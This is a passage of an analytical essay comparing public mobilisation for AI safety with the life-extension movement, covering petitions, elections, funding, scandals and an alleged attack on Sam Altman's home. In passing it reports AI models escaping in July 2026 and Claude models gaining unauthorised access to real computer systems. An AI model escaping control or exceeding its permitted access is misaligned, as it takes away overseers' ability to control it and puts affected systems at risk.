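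That is far fewer than Ekō's 340,000, but the signatories included the head of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing. One signatory, John Schulman, hoped the letter would create "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows. Common knowledge matters because no company wants to slow down alone. An engineer who wants a slowdown may stay silent until she learns that a thousand colleagues and competitors want the same thing.

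Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a backlash among OpenAI's staff led the company's president, Greg Brockman, to withdraw a $25 million donation to Leading the Future. The group is a super PAC, an American campaign organisation that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and was founded to discourage AI regulation.

### A march in London and a petition in Pennsylvania

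On 28 February 2026 protesters marched to the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Google DeepMind. The forum post puts attendance at about 300, calls the march PauseAI's biggest protest ever, and says the organisers considered it a major step forward. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) confirms the date and the targets but gives no attendance figure. It also describes a coalition of groups that wanted binding citizens' assemblies on AI as well as a global pause, so some of the 300 may not have come to support the pause.

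The forum post contrasts the march with a petition that got more than 1,800 signatures and ended a data centre project in a small Pennsylvania town. This figure is also second-hand, and the comparison is unfair to PauseAI because marching takes most of a day and signing takes a minute. ControlAI's petition got more than 100 times as many signatures as the Pennsylvania one.

But the Pennsylvania signatures came from the people of one small town and went to the officials who could refuse the project. If all 200,000 of ControlAI's signers lived in Britain and were spread evenly over its 650 constituencies, each MP would have about 300 of them, a sixth of the number who signed in Pennsylvania.

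Similar campaigns have spread quickly. According to the forum post, there are more than 800 community groups in 49 states, more than double the number at the start of 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of construction in the first three months of the year. Delayed projects often go ahead later, so some of that construction will probably still happen.

The elections of November 2026 are firmer evidence. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes votes in 13 states. In Ohio, ten cities and villages voted on charter changes backed by a local movement, and all ten passed them, several with 70% or more of the vote. No AI-safety campaign has had nearly this much success.

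Data centres were also an issue in races for higher office. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also says that anger over data centres helped shape key races. Ruddock cautions that statewide victories rarely depend on one issue. Voters who blame data centres for their electricity bills may well have told pollsters that they were voting on the economy.

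In his Senate campaign in Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed linked data centres to the cost of living and supported a local moratorium on building them. In October he also called for a ban on superintelligence and on AI systems that improve themselves, which he described as "the existential crisis of our time". He won, which shows that a candidate in a competitive state can propose such a ban and still get elected, though not that Michigan voted for one.

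### Money in the midterms

Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from technology investors and Brockman. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores lost, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin found that the group had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

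Meanwhile, groups that favour AI safety were raising money. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave another $3 million to support Scott Wiener, a Californian with a long record on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost. Republicans did badly overall in that election, so many of these candidates would probably have lost anyway.

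These donations are a poor measure of public mobilisation because a few hundred well-paid people can fund a super PAC without any change in public behaviour. Anthropic backs Public First, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave some of the other money.

### What supporters of life extension have done

Life-extension advocates have asked the public for donations more often than for protests. In 2015, the first campaign on Lifespan.io's crowdfunding site raised about $46,000, against a target of $30,000, for work on moving mitochondrial genes into the cell nucleus, where they should be safer from damage. The researchers published results in 2016.

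Crowdfunding avoids the problems that keep people from acting on AI. The request is clear, even a small donation buys something the donor can later read about, and a campaign doesn't need majority support. The drawback is scale, since $46,000 can pay for one experiment but a large clinical trial costs tens of millions.

Signatures have a smaller role. Researchers and advocates launched the Dublin Longevity Declaration in 2023 to call for an immediate expansion of research on extending healthy human lifespans. Like the 2023 statement on AI, it depends mainly on the standing of the specialists who signed it. Attendance at events such as Vitalist Bay is a weaker sign of mobilisation, because people also go to hear talks, socialise and make business contacts.

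In the 2019 European election, the German party for rejuvenation research received roughly 70,000 votes, or 0.2%. Germany had no minimum vote share for that election, and three small parties each won a seat with about 0.7%, so the party needed more than three times as many votes to win one. It was then called the Party for Health Research, so some people may have voted for it because they liked the idea of health research, and might not have done so if its name had mentioned rejuvenation.

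Some advocates say bluntly that the public has done little. In *Longevity Advocacy in 2025*, Anastasia Egorova, head of the organisation Open Longevity, called the movement "mostly irrelevant" and saw no obvious wins that year. Adam Gries was more hopeful, citing new state laws and sympathetic officials in Washington. A few lobbyists and appointments produced those successes without a large public following, so both can be right.

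### The cancer campaign as a model

Keith Comito, as president of the foundation behind Lifespan.io, wanted to build such a following by copying the American campaign against cancer. After the Second World War, the health campaigner Mary Lasker and the Boston physician Sidney Farber turned a disease people hardly mentioned in public into a national cause.

In 1948 a radio programme introduced listeners to one of Farber's young patients, called "Jimmy" to protect his privacy. Players from his favourite baseball team visited him during the broadcast, and the host asked for donations to buy the boy a television so he could watch their games. Listeners sent more than $200,000, and the Jimmy Fund became a permanent charity. Lasker lobbied politicians and newspapers. In 1971 the advice columnist Ann Landers asked her readers to write to their senators in support of a cancer bill, and hundreds of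 thousands did. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act that December.

Comito planned to give supporters a steady series of things to do, starting with crowdfunded projects, and to bring in groups with their own audiences, such as science YouTubers, video-game charities and religious communities. The plan copies the campaign's method well, but the conditions in which the campaign took place are harder to reproduce.

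Jimmy was a sick child, and nobody thought his illness was natural or good for society. Ageing has no equivalent patient, because everyone ages, most of the people it kills are old, and their families usually blame a heart attack or cancer. In a Pew survey, more than half of Americans said treatments for ageing would be fundamentally unnatural. AI-safety campaigners have a closer equivalent in Megan Garcia, the bereaved mother who campaigns for AI regulation, though her story is about a chatbot, not extinction.

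Farber could also point to some children with leukaemia whom his drugs had put into remission. The remissions were temporary, but parents could see them. Advocates of life extension can point to mice that live longer, but not to a treatment that has clearly slowed ageing in people.

Finally, Landers's readers had a bill to support, and life-extension advocates have one too. The proposed THRIVE Act would create a new route for US regulators to approve products that extend healthspan, and would reward the companies that develop them with periods of market exclusivity. The request is specific, but hundreds of thousands of people seem unlikely to write to Congress about market exclusivity. A demand for a fixed sum for ageing research would suit a mass campaign better.

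Lasker herself supplied money, persistence and access to powerful people. The movement is less short of these, as it already has rich donors, a lobbying group and a caucus in Congress.

### Whether warnings of extinction moved anyone

In November 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* claimed that warnings of extinction had failed to produce sustained public mobilisation. Five months earlier, Social Change Lab had gone further in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, saying there was no mass movement on AI of any kind. The article said a movement needs shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political openings. AI had produced scattered resistance, such as the Hollywood strikes of 2023, but no trigger event.

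By the autumn of 2026, AI-safety campaigners had most of these. The escape of the AI models in July was a plausible trigger event, safety-minded donors were spending millions, and the midterms were a political opening. Leaders had also appeared. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported plans for a September event that would bring together the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

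The order of events helps separate the effect of campaigning from the effect of AI itself. ControlAI had its 200,000 signatures by February, five months before the escape, and the superintelligence statement, the London march and the Pro-Human declaration also came before the escape. By then, campaigners had persuaded a few hundred thousand people to sign something and a few hundred to march. They can fairly claim most of the credit for this, although rapid progress in AI must have made their warnings easier to believe.

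The cause of the employees' letter is harder to establish. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) linked it to the models that had escaped. But collecting more than a thousand signatures at rival companies takes time, so the organisers may have started before the incident. The letter is about automated research, and several signatories wrote that the recent speed of progress had shocked them. They had seen that progress in their own jobs and hardly needed a campaign to tell them about it, though campaigners may still have made it more respectable to say so in public.

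Hashim and Irwin mainly blame Leading the Future's troubles on the year's incidents and the backlash that followed. The votes on data centres had little to do with the incidents or the warnings, since people were protecting their water, bills and surroundings. Team Human's signatures also cannot explain the voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, because the campaign had not yet delivered any signatures.

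The November 2025 claim was therefore roughly right when it appeared but is now too strong. The demand to slow AI down before humans lose control of it now has well-known supporters and at least one senator-elect who wants a ban. But most of the growth followed alarming events, and most members of the public who took part did no more than sign. Whether the mobilisation is "sustained" will depend on what they do after attention to the July incident fades.

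Social Change Lab argued that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements, which fits 2026 well. When the models escaped, the campaigners already had petitions, draft laws and lists of worried experts. ControlAI and Ekō could test the argument with records they presumably keep. If signatures jumped in the days after the escape and hardly moved after a sponsored video, the incident led most people to sign. If signatures had been climbing steadily since the spring, the campaigns were responsible for more of them.

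## What wide attention costs a cause

Once a cause is well known, its advocates can no longer choose who speaks for it or what people do in its name. For life extension, the main harm has been lost credibility. AI safety has also lost credibility, and in April 2026 a man who had written about human extinction allegedly tried to kill the head of an AI company.

### Selling under the cause's name

Supplement sellers can print "longevity" on a bottle without paying for any research, and customers who feel cheated may blame researchers as well as the seller. The founders of Vitalism thought all the existing names were spoiled. "We needed some new word," Adam Gries said in 2024. According to *Meet the Vitalists*, clinics had used "anti-aging" to sell treatments, much as supplement makers had used "longevity", and "transhumanism" covered far more than defeating death.

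Clinics could also start calling themselves Vitalist. The movement's foundation has begun to certify biotech companies, which might protect the name if customers learned to look for the certificate. But no treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, so the foundation can vouch for a company's aims and hardly for its products. Gries also says that he and his colleagues suggested ideas for the Montana law that lets clinics sell experimental treatments. If those treatments disappoint people, Vitalism could end up with the same problem as "longevity".

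Bryan Johnson is a harder case, because he both promotes the cause and sells supplements under his own brand. He is also trying to start a religion called Don't Die. About 300 people signed up for the day he spoke at Vitalist Bay, more than in the previous week, and the reporter thought he might be the reason. He can draw a crowd that already cares about living longer, but there is no public evidence that his fame has brought money to research. Organisations that take small donations could check whether they received more after his Netflix film came out. Until they do, because he mostly shows people his diet and sleep, it seems more likely that he has made them curious about those than about laboratory research.

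AI companies can use the danger of AI in their own publicity. In July 2026, Anthropic showed a 90-second film during the World Cup. Image researchers at STALKR helped make it, and their *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) describes some of its pictures as "outright provocative". The film opens with a burning house. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the film cuts to a cemetery when a voice asks who will hit the brakes if necessary. It ends with the line "There's hope in hard questions".

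Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) presents the film as part of an effort to learn what the public hopes and fears. The company had surveyed 52,000 Americans, and it promised to report what it did about the questions people sent in. Landymore thought Anthropic was trying to look like the industry's good guys. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* made a similar criticism, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he had taken the film for satire.

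People who have seen gravestones in Anthropic's advertisement may take campaigners' next warning for an advertisement too. MIRI released its own film about extinction four months after Anthropic's. Nobody seems to have measured whether Anthropic's film made people more suspicious of MIRI's, though many people already suspected the motives of company heads who warn about AI.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denies that such warnings are the main reason the public dislikes AI. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August, he calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies and governments, one that goes back decades. He doubts that cheerful marketing would help and writes that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." This answer clearly serves his interests, but it is plausible because people who distrust a company can dislike both its promises and its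 warnings.

Campaigners can partly escape the suspicion by citing incidents that companies would rather have avoided. On 30 July, three weeks after it announced the campaign, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Few customers want a product that does this, though a cynic might still call the report a boast about how capable the models are.

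### Damage from spokespeople

When one person is the public face of a movement, that person's disgrace also discredits the movement. De Grey drew many people into life extension, including Gries. In August 2021, Laura Deming of the Longevity Fund and Celine Halioua, who heads a company that works on extending dogs' lives, publicly accused him of sexual harassment. Both were students at the time of the alleged behaviour, and one was a minor, according to Endpoints News' *Independent investigation confirms sexual harassment allegations against Aubrey de Grey*.

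The SENS Research Foundation suspended de Grey and hired a law firm to investigate. It dismissed him before the firm had finished because it feared he would impede the inquiry (Buntz 2021, *SENS Research Foundation cuts ties with Aubrey de Grey*). In September the investigators concluded that he had sexually harassed both women, according to an update to Akst's *Aubrey de Grey on Leave After Sexual Harassment Allegations*. De Grey later said in *Meet the Vitalists* that he had "never disputed" one of two reported remarks but denied making the other, and that his continued standing in the field "speaks for itself".

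Some advocates defended him. Stolyarov (2021), in *Aubrey de Grey Did Not Receive Fair Treatment in the Investigation*, argued that the board had made up its mind before the inquiry ended and then used the report to justify the dismissal. The order of events doesn't prove that, because the board said it dismissed him for interference, which it could judge before the harassment findings were ready. The order also has no bearing on whether those findings were correct. The transhumanist organisation Humanity+ kept him as an adviser. Its *STAT Article Clarification* dismissed a news report of a further complaint as "unfounded scuttlebutt" and suggested that the report might be an attempt to undermine the whole longevity industry.

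That last suggestion shows how a movement can make the damage worse. If advocates treat a complaint about one man as an attack on the cause, outsiders have more reason to judge the cause by him. Both complainants were also building organisations in the field, so the behaviour harmed the sort of people the field needs. It is unclear how much money the affair cost. The foundation continued for three more years before merging with Lifespan.io, and de Grey found enough support to start another organisation.

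AI safety has no equivalent single figure, but the public often associates it with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that gave the field much of its early money and talent. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's best-known donors, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 amid suspicions of fraud. According to the forum post *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, much of the movement then adopted a "PR mentality". Another post, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The Vitalists likewise gave up the word "longevity".

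A new label won't satisfy critics who object to where these people work and who pays them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Some people in AI safety also worry about the closeness to AI companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, said that if people deeply worried about the climate had started the three largest oil companies, observers might suspect that something had gone wrong.

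An online exchange shows how the conflict of interest works. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued against turning AI safety into an activist movement, and a reader called Linch asked him to draw attention to his employer. Ngo did so within an hour. Linch explained that he had started to think much better of advertising after joining Google, and slowly grew cynical about it again after leaving. If his experience is typical, working for a company can bias even honest people, and disclosure helps readers allow for the bias but doesn't remove it.

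The charge fits the companies' employees, funders and advisers better than it fits the campaigners. ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI want to stop these companies from building their most ambitious products, so they are unlikely to be acting on the companies' behalf. But a voter who has heard only that "AI safety people" run Anthropic cannot easily tell the groups apart.

### What a slogan leaves out

In his 2005 TED talk, de Grey predicted that people would live to 1,000. This is roughly consistent with the death rates of young adults today. Someone whose risk of dying stays at *p* per year lives for another 1/*p* years on average, and a young adult in a rich country has a risk of very roughly one in a thousand. A person whose body stayed young would therefore live about 1,000 years on average before dying from an accident or some other misfortune.

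The claim that people could "live to 1,000" depends on medicine reaching longevity escape velocity and keeping the body young for all that time. Stated without those conditions, it sounds like a promise about a particular drug. The reporter for *Meet the Vitalists* had seen scientists roll their eyes at people who talked this way and turn their backs on them. But such talk also recruited the people who now run the movement, and a careful lecture on cell repair might have left both the scientists and the recruits unmoved.

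The clearest example from AI safety is in Yudkowsky's writing. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI "under present conditions", he expected everyone to die. The title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits both "under present conditions" and "expect". Someone who knows only the title could conclude that no amount of research would make superintelligence safe, and that funding such research is pointless.

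Ngo's other objection to the phrase "we all die" is that nobody can justify that much confidence. He thinks that even if a hostile AI seized power, humans might have a range of futures, some very good, as gorillas do under humans. The gorilla comparison is not very reassuring, but his point about confidence is stronger, since the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 5%. The title represents its authors' views fairly well but misrepresents the field's, and many listeners will not know that the two differ.

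Careful wording can also make it harder to draw a crowd. In March 2026 protesters in San Francisco asked AI companies to commit to a pause if everyone else did the same. Transformer puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and suggests that such hedged demands can rally only so many people. That seems plausible, since a conditional demand is hard for a large crowd to chant, but the small turnout could have other causes.

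### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

American campaigners often worry that their cause will divide the parties, as climate change did. In 2008 the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, supported a cap on greenhouse-gas emissions, and the former Republican speaker Newt Gingrich made an advertisement with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi calling for action on the climate. Three years later, when Gingrich was running for president, he apologised for the advertisement. One explanation is that voters take their views from their own party's leaders, and Al Gore, a former Democratic candidate for president, had become the best-known advocate of climate action. But fossil-fuel companies had money at stake and the proposed laws were expensive, so the parties might well have split without him.

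Opinion on AI is moving in a similar direction. By 2026 liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to tell YouGov they were concerned that AI might end humanity, because their concern had grown while conservatives' had not. Some of those liberals may be concerned because they distrust a Republican government to control the technology, in which case the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

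The parties have not taken opposite sides on AI. Majorities of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too quickly, and the Senate voted almost unanimously in 2025 not to block state AI laws. The campaigners have allies on the left and the right, and Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. The midterm success of Democrats who opposed data centres is a riskier development, because it gives their party a reason to adopt the issue as its own and Republicans a reason to defend the industry.

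Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement could squander the credibility of AI safety's experts and the public's vague support for regulation, which he sees as the cause's best assets. Vague bipartisan support is easier to lose than to win back. But effective altruists had already made enemies on both sides without a popular movement. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley considers them almost as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

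There seems to be no polling on whether life extension divides Americans by party. Its advocates have recently succeeded mostly with Republicans and with states that already favour deregulation. That could become a problem if voters start to see longevity as another Trump administration project and the next administration is Democratic.

### Warnings that helped to start AI companies

Warnings that AI could soon become immensely powerful can also make ambitious people want to build it. According to the Transformer article, Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

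Altman's own statements support this. In a February 2015 blog post, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping the AI company DeepMind get funded, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

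The 2015 post is better evidence than the 2023 message because Altman wrote it before he had a company to defend. The 2023 message was partly a tease aimed at a man who wanted the opposite, and Altman benefits from sharing the responsibility with his best-known critic. Still, he had no need to invent the claim. The pattern repeated when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to focus on developing AI safely.

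Nobody can know how AI would have developed without these warnings. Google and others were already investing heavily in machine learning by 2014, so someone would probably have built large language models anyway, perhaps a few years later. That delay would have mattered because it would have given safety researchers more time.

Inspiring people to start AI companies is probably not a cost of wide attention. *Superintelligence* sold well, but the readers it prompted to do so were a few people with money or rare technical skills, the same audience that niche advocates seek out. Wide attention mostly adds ordinary readers, who can't start an AI company but can vote to regulate one. The danger is also smaller now, because investors already know that AI might be powerful.

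### Violence

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, police say, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured. *If I am going to advocate for others to kill* (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he faces state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, as well as federal charges. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

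The evidence on motive is mixed. According to the federal complaint, the suspect was carrying a document that opposed AI, threatened Altman and discussed "our impending extinction". The document also said that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example". KRDO reported that before the attack he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of an American health insurer. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel and might have been an accomplice.

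His lawyer gave another explanation at a hearing in July, saying he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026). Both explanations can be true, because a psychotic person's fears still draw their content from somewhere. If the allegations are true, warnings of extinction probably influenced his choice of target, but nobody can say whether he would have attacked someone else or no one without them.

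PauseAI had to explain its connection to him because he had joined its public Discord server, an online chat forum, about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and says that he posted 34 messages, held no role and attended no events. In one message, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act." None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI also admits that a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack, as part of the usual process for banning someone, and stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them.

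He also joined the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that uses civil disobedience, and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group says it told him firmly that it would, and that he stopped posting. Any responsible moderator would have given the same answer, but the exchange also ended the group's contact with someone who was thinking about violence.

In November 2025, Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Stop AI said that it had itself warned the security teams of the major AI companies, according to a statement quoted in the forum discussion *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Holly Elmore, who leads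 PauseAI US, told Fortune that she had earlier expelled Stop AI's founders from her movement because they wanted to break the law.

Critics think condemning violence is not enough. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) makes a similar case. San Francisco's district attorney asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

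Simple arithmetic supports Weiss-Blatt's concern. More than 40 million American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction. If one in ten million of them turned to violence, that would be four people. At that rate, holding the belief would barely predict whether a given person would become violent, and campaigners could not identify the four in advance.

The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, because clips surfaced in which he had called burning down laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. The decision to part ways was clearly right, because a listener already inclined to violence could act on the original remark without waiting for his clarification.

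Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people should not confuse groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force. He pointed out that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. PauseAI similarly argues that organised protest gives frightened people something peaceful to do, and that the alternative is individuals acting alone. The Transformer article adds that decades of warnings about the climate have not led to comparable attacks on oil executives. This is encouraging, but climate campaigners rarely say that a handful of named people may kill everyone within a few years. Neither side has good evidence on whether joining a movement makes an angry person more or less dangerous.

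Hostility to AI also has sources other than fear of extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre (Combating Terrorism Center, *Beyond Misuse*). By September, local officials elsewhere were reporting threats, and police were arresting residents at public meetings about data centres (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). Many of the people online who cheered the attack on Altman's home seemed to have no connection with AI safety, whose advocates mostly condemned it.

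The AI companies' own language may contribute to anti-tech extremism. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that calling AI both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. Campaigners' message that lawmakers can still stop the danger should be less likely to do so. Life extension has had no comparable attack, probably in part because its supporters blame most deaths on biology rather than on people who could be targeted.

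### What staying small costs

A small movement can't claim to have the public's backing. In 2023 Vitalism's founders hoped to persuade five to ten thousand supporters to move to Rhode Island, where they could influence state elections. Gries says he can find tens of thousands of Vitalists, but most won't move for the cause, and some won't admit in public that they support it. The founders turned to lobbying instead, and their lobbying has helped loosen rules on experimental treatments.

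Lobbying is much less likely to win the money longevity advocates want. Gries has asked what the world could do for longevity with 1% of GDP. In the United States that would be about $300 billion a year, more than 800 times what the National Institute on Aging gives its division for the biology of ageing. No government is likely to spend that much on something half the public thinks would be bad for society. AI safety advocates have a similar problem with a worldwide ban, because governments would have to enforce it for decades, through many elections.

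Another drawback is dependence on a few donors. The SENS Research Foundation raised $2.33 million in its campaign at the end of 2020, mostly thanks to major donors, according to Live Forever Club's *SENS Annual Report 2021*. PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute. A programme could therefore close if one donor changed their mind, and the collapse of FTX showed effective altruists that a donor can disappear within days. Donors also influence what an organisation works on. Aparicio wants the longevity field to decide how much say investors and technology millionaires should have over its direction, which is hard while they provide most of its funding.

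Obscurity also lets other people define the issue. People in AI safety deliberately kept much of their work away from the public for years, partly for fear of setting off a race. The Transformer article argues that this left a gap for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals. The investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate the risks "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". Such a charge is easier to believe about an unfamiliar group. Akshyae Singh, who trains creators of AI-safety videos, says most people respond to effective altruists with "Who are you guys?"

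The AI safety field has also missed likely allies. Seismic's 2025 survey found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but few women work in AI safety, especially in technical jobs. When 17 prominent people in the field were asked about its biggest mistakes, their main complaints were that it was too theoretical and too insular.

Leicht accepts that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution. He still worries that a broad movement would take up everybody's grievances and stop talking about extinction. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that whoever takes part will shape them. On AI, McCoy has the better argument, because the fights over jobs, children and data centres have already begun and will go on whether or not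 anyone mentions extinction.

The life extension movement is freer to avoid publicity because no powerful industry opposes it. But staying small did not stop supplement sellers from taking over the word "longevity" while the movement was still too little known for most customers to distinguish it from the sellers.
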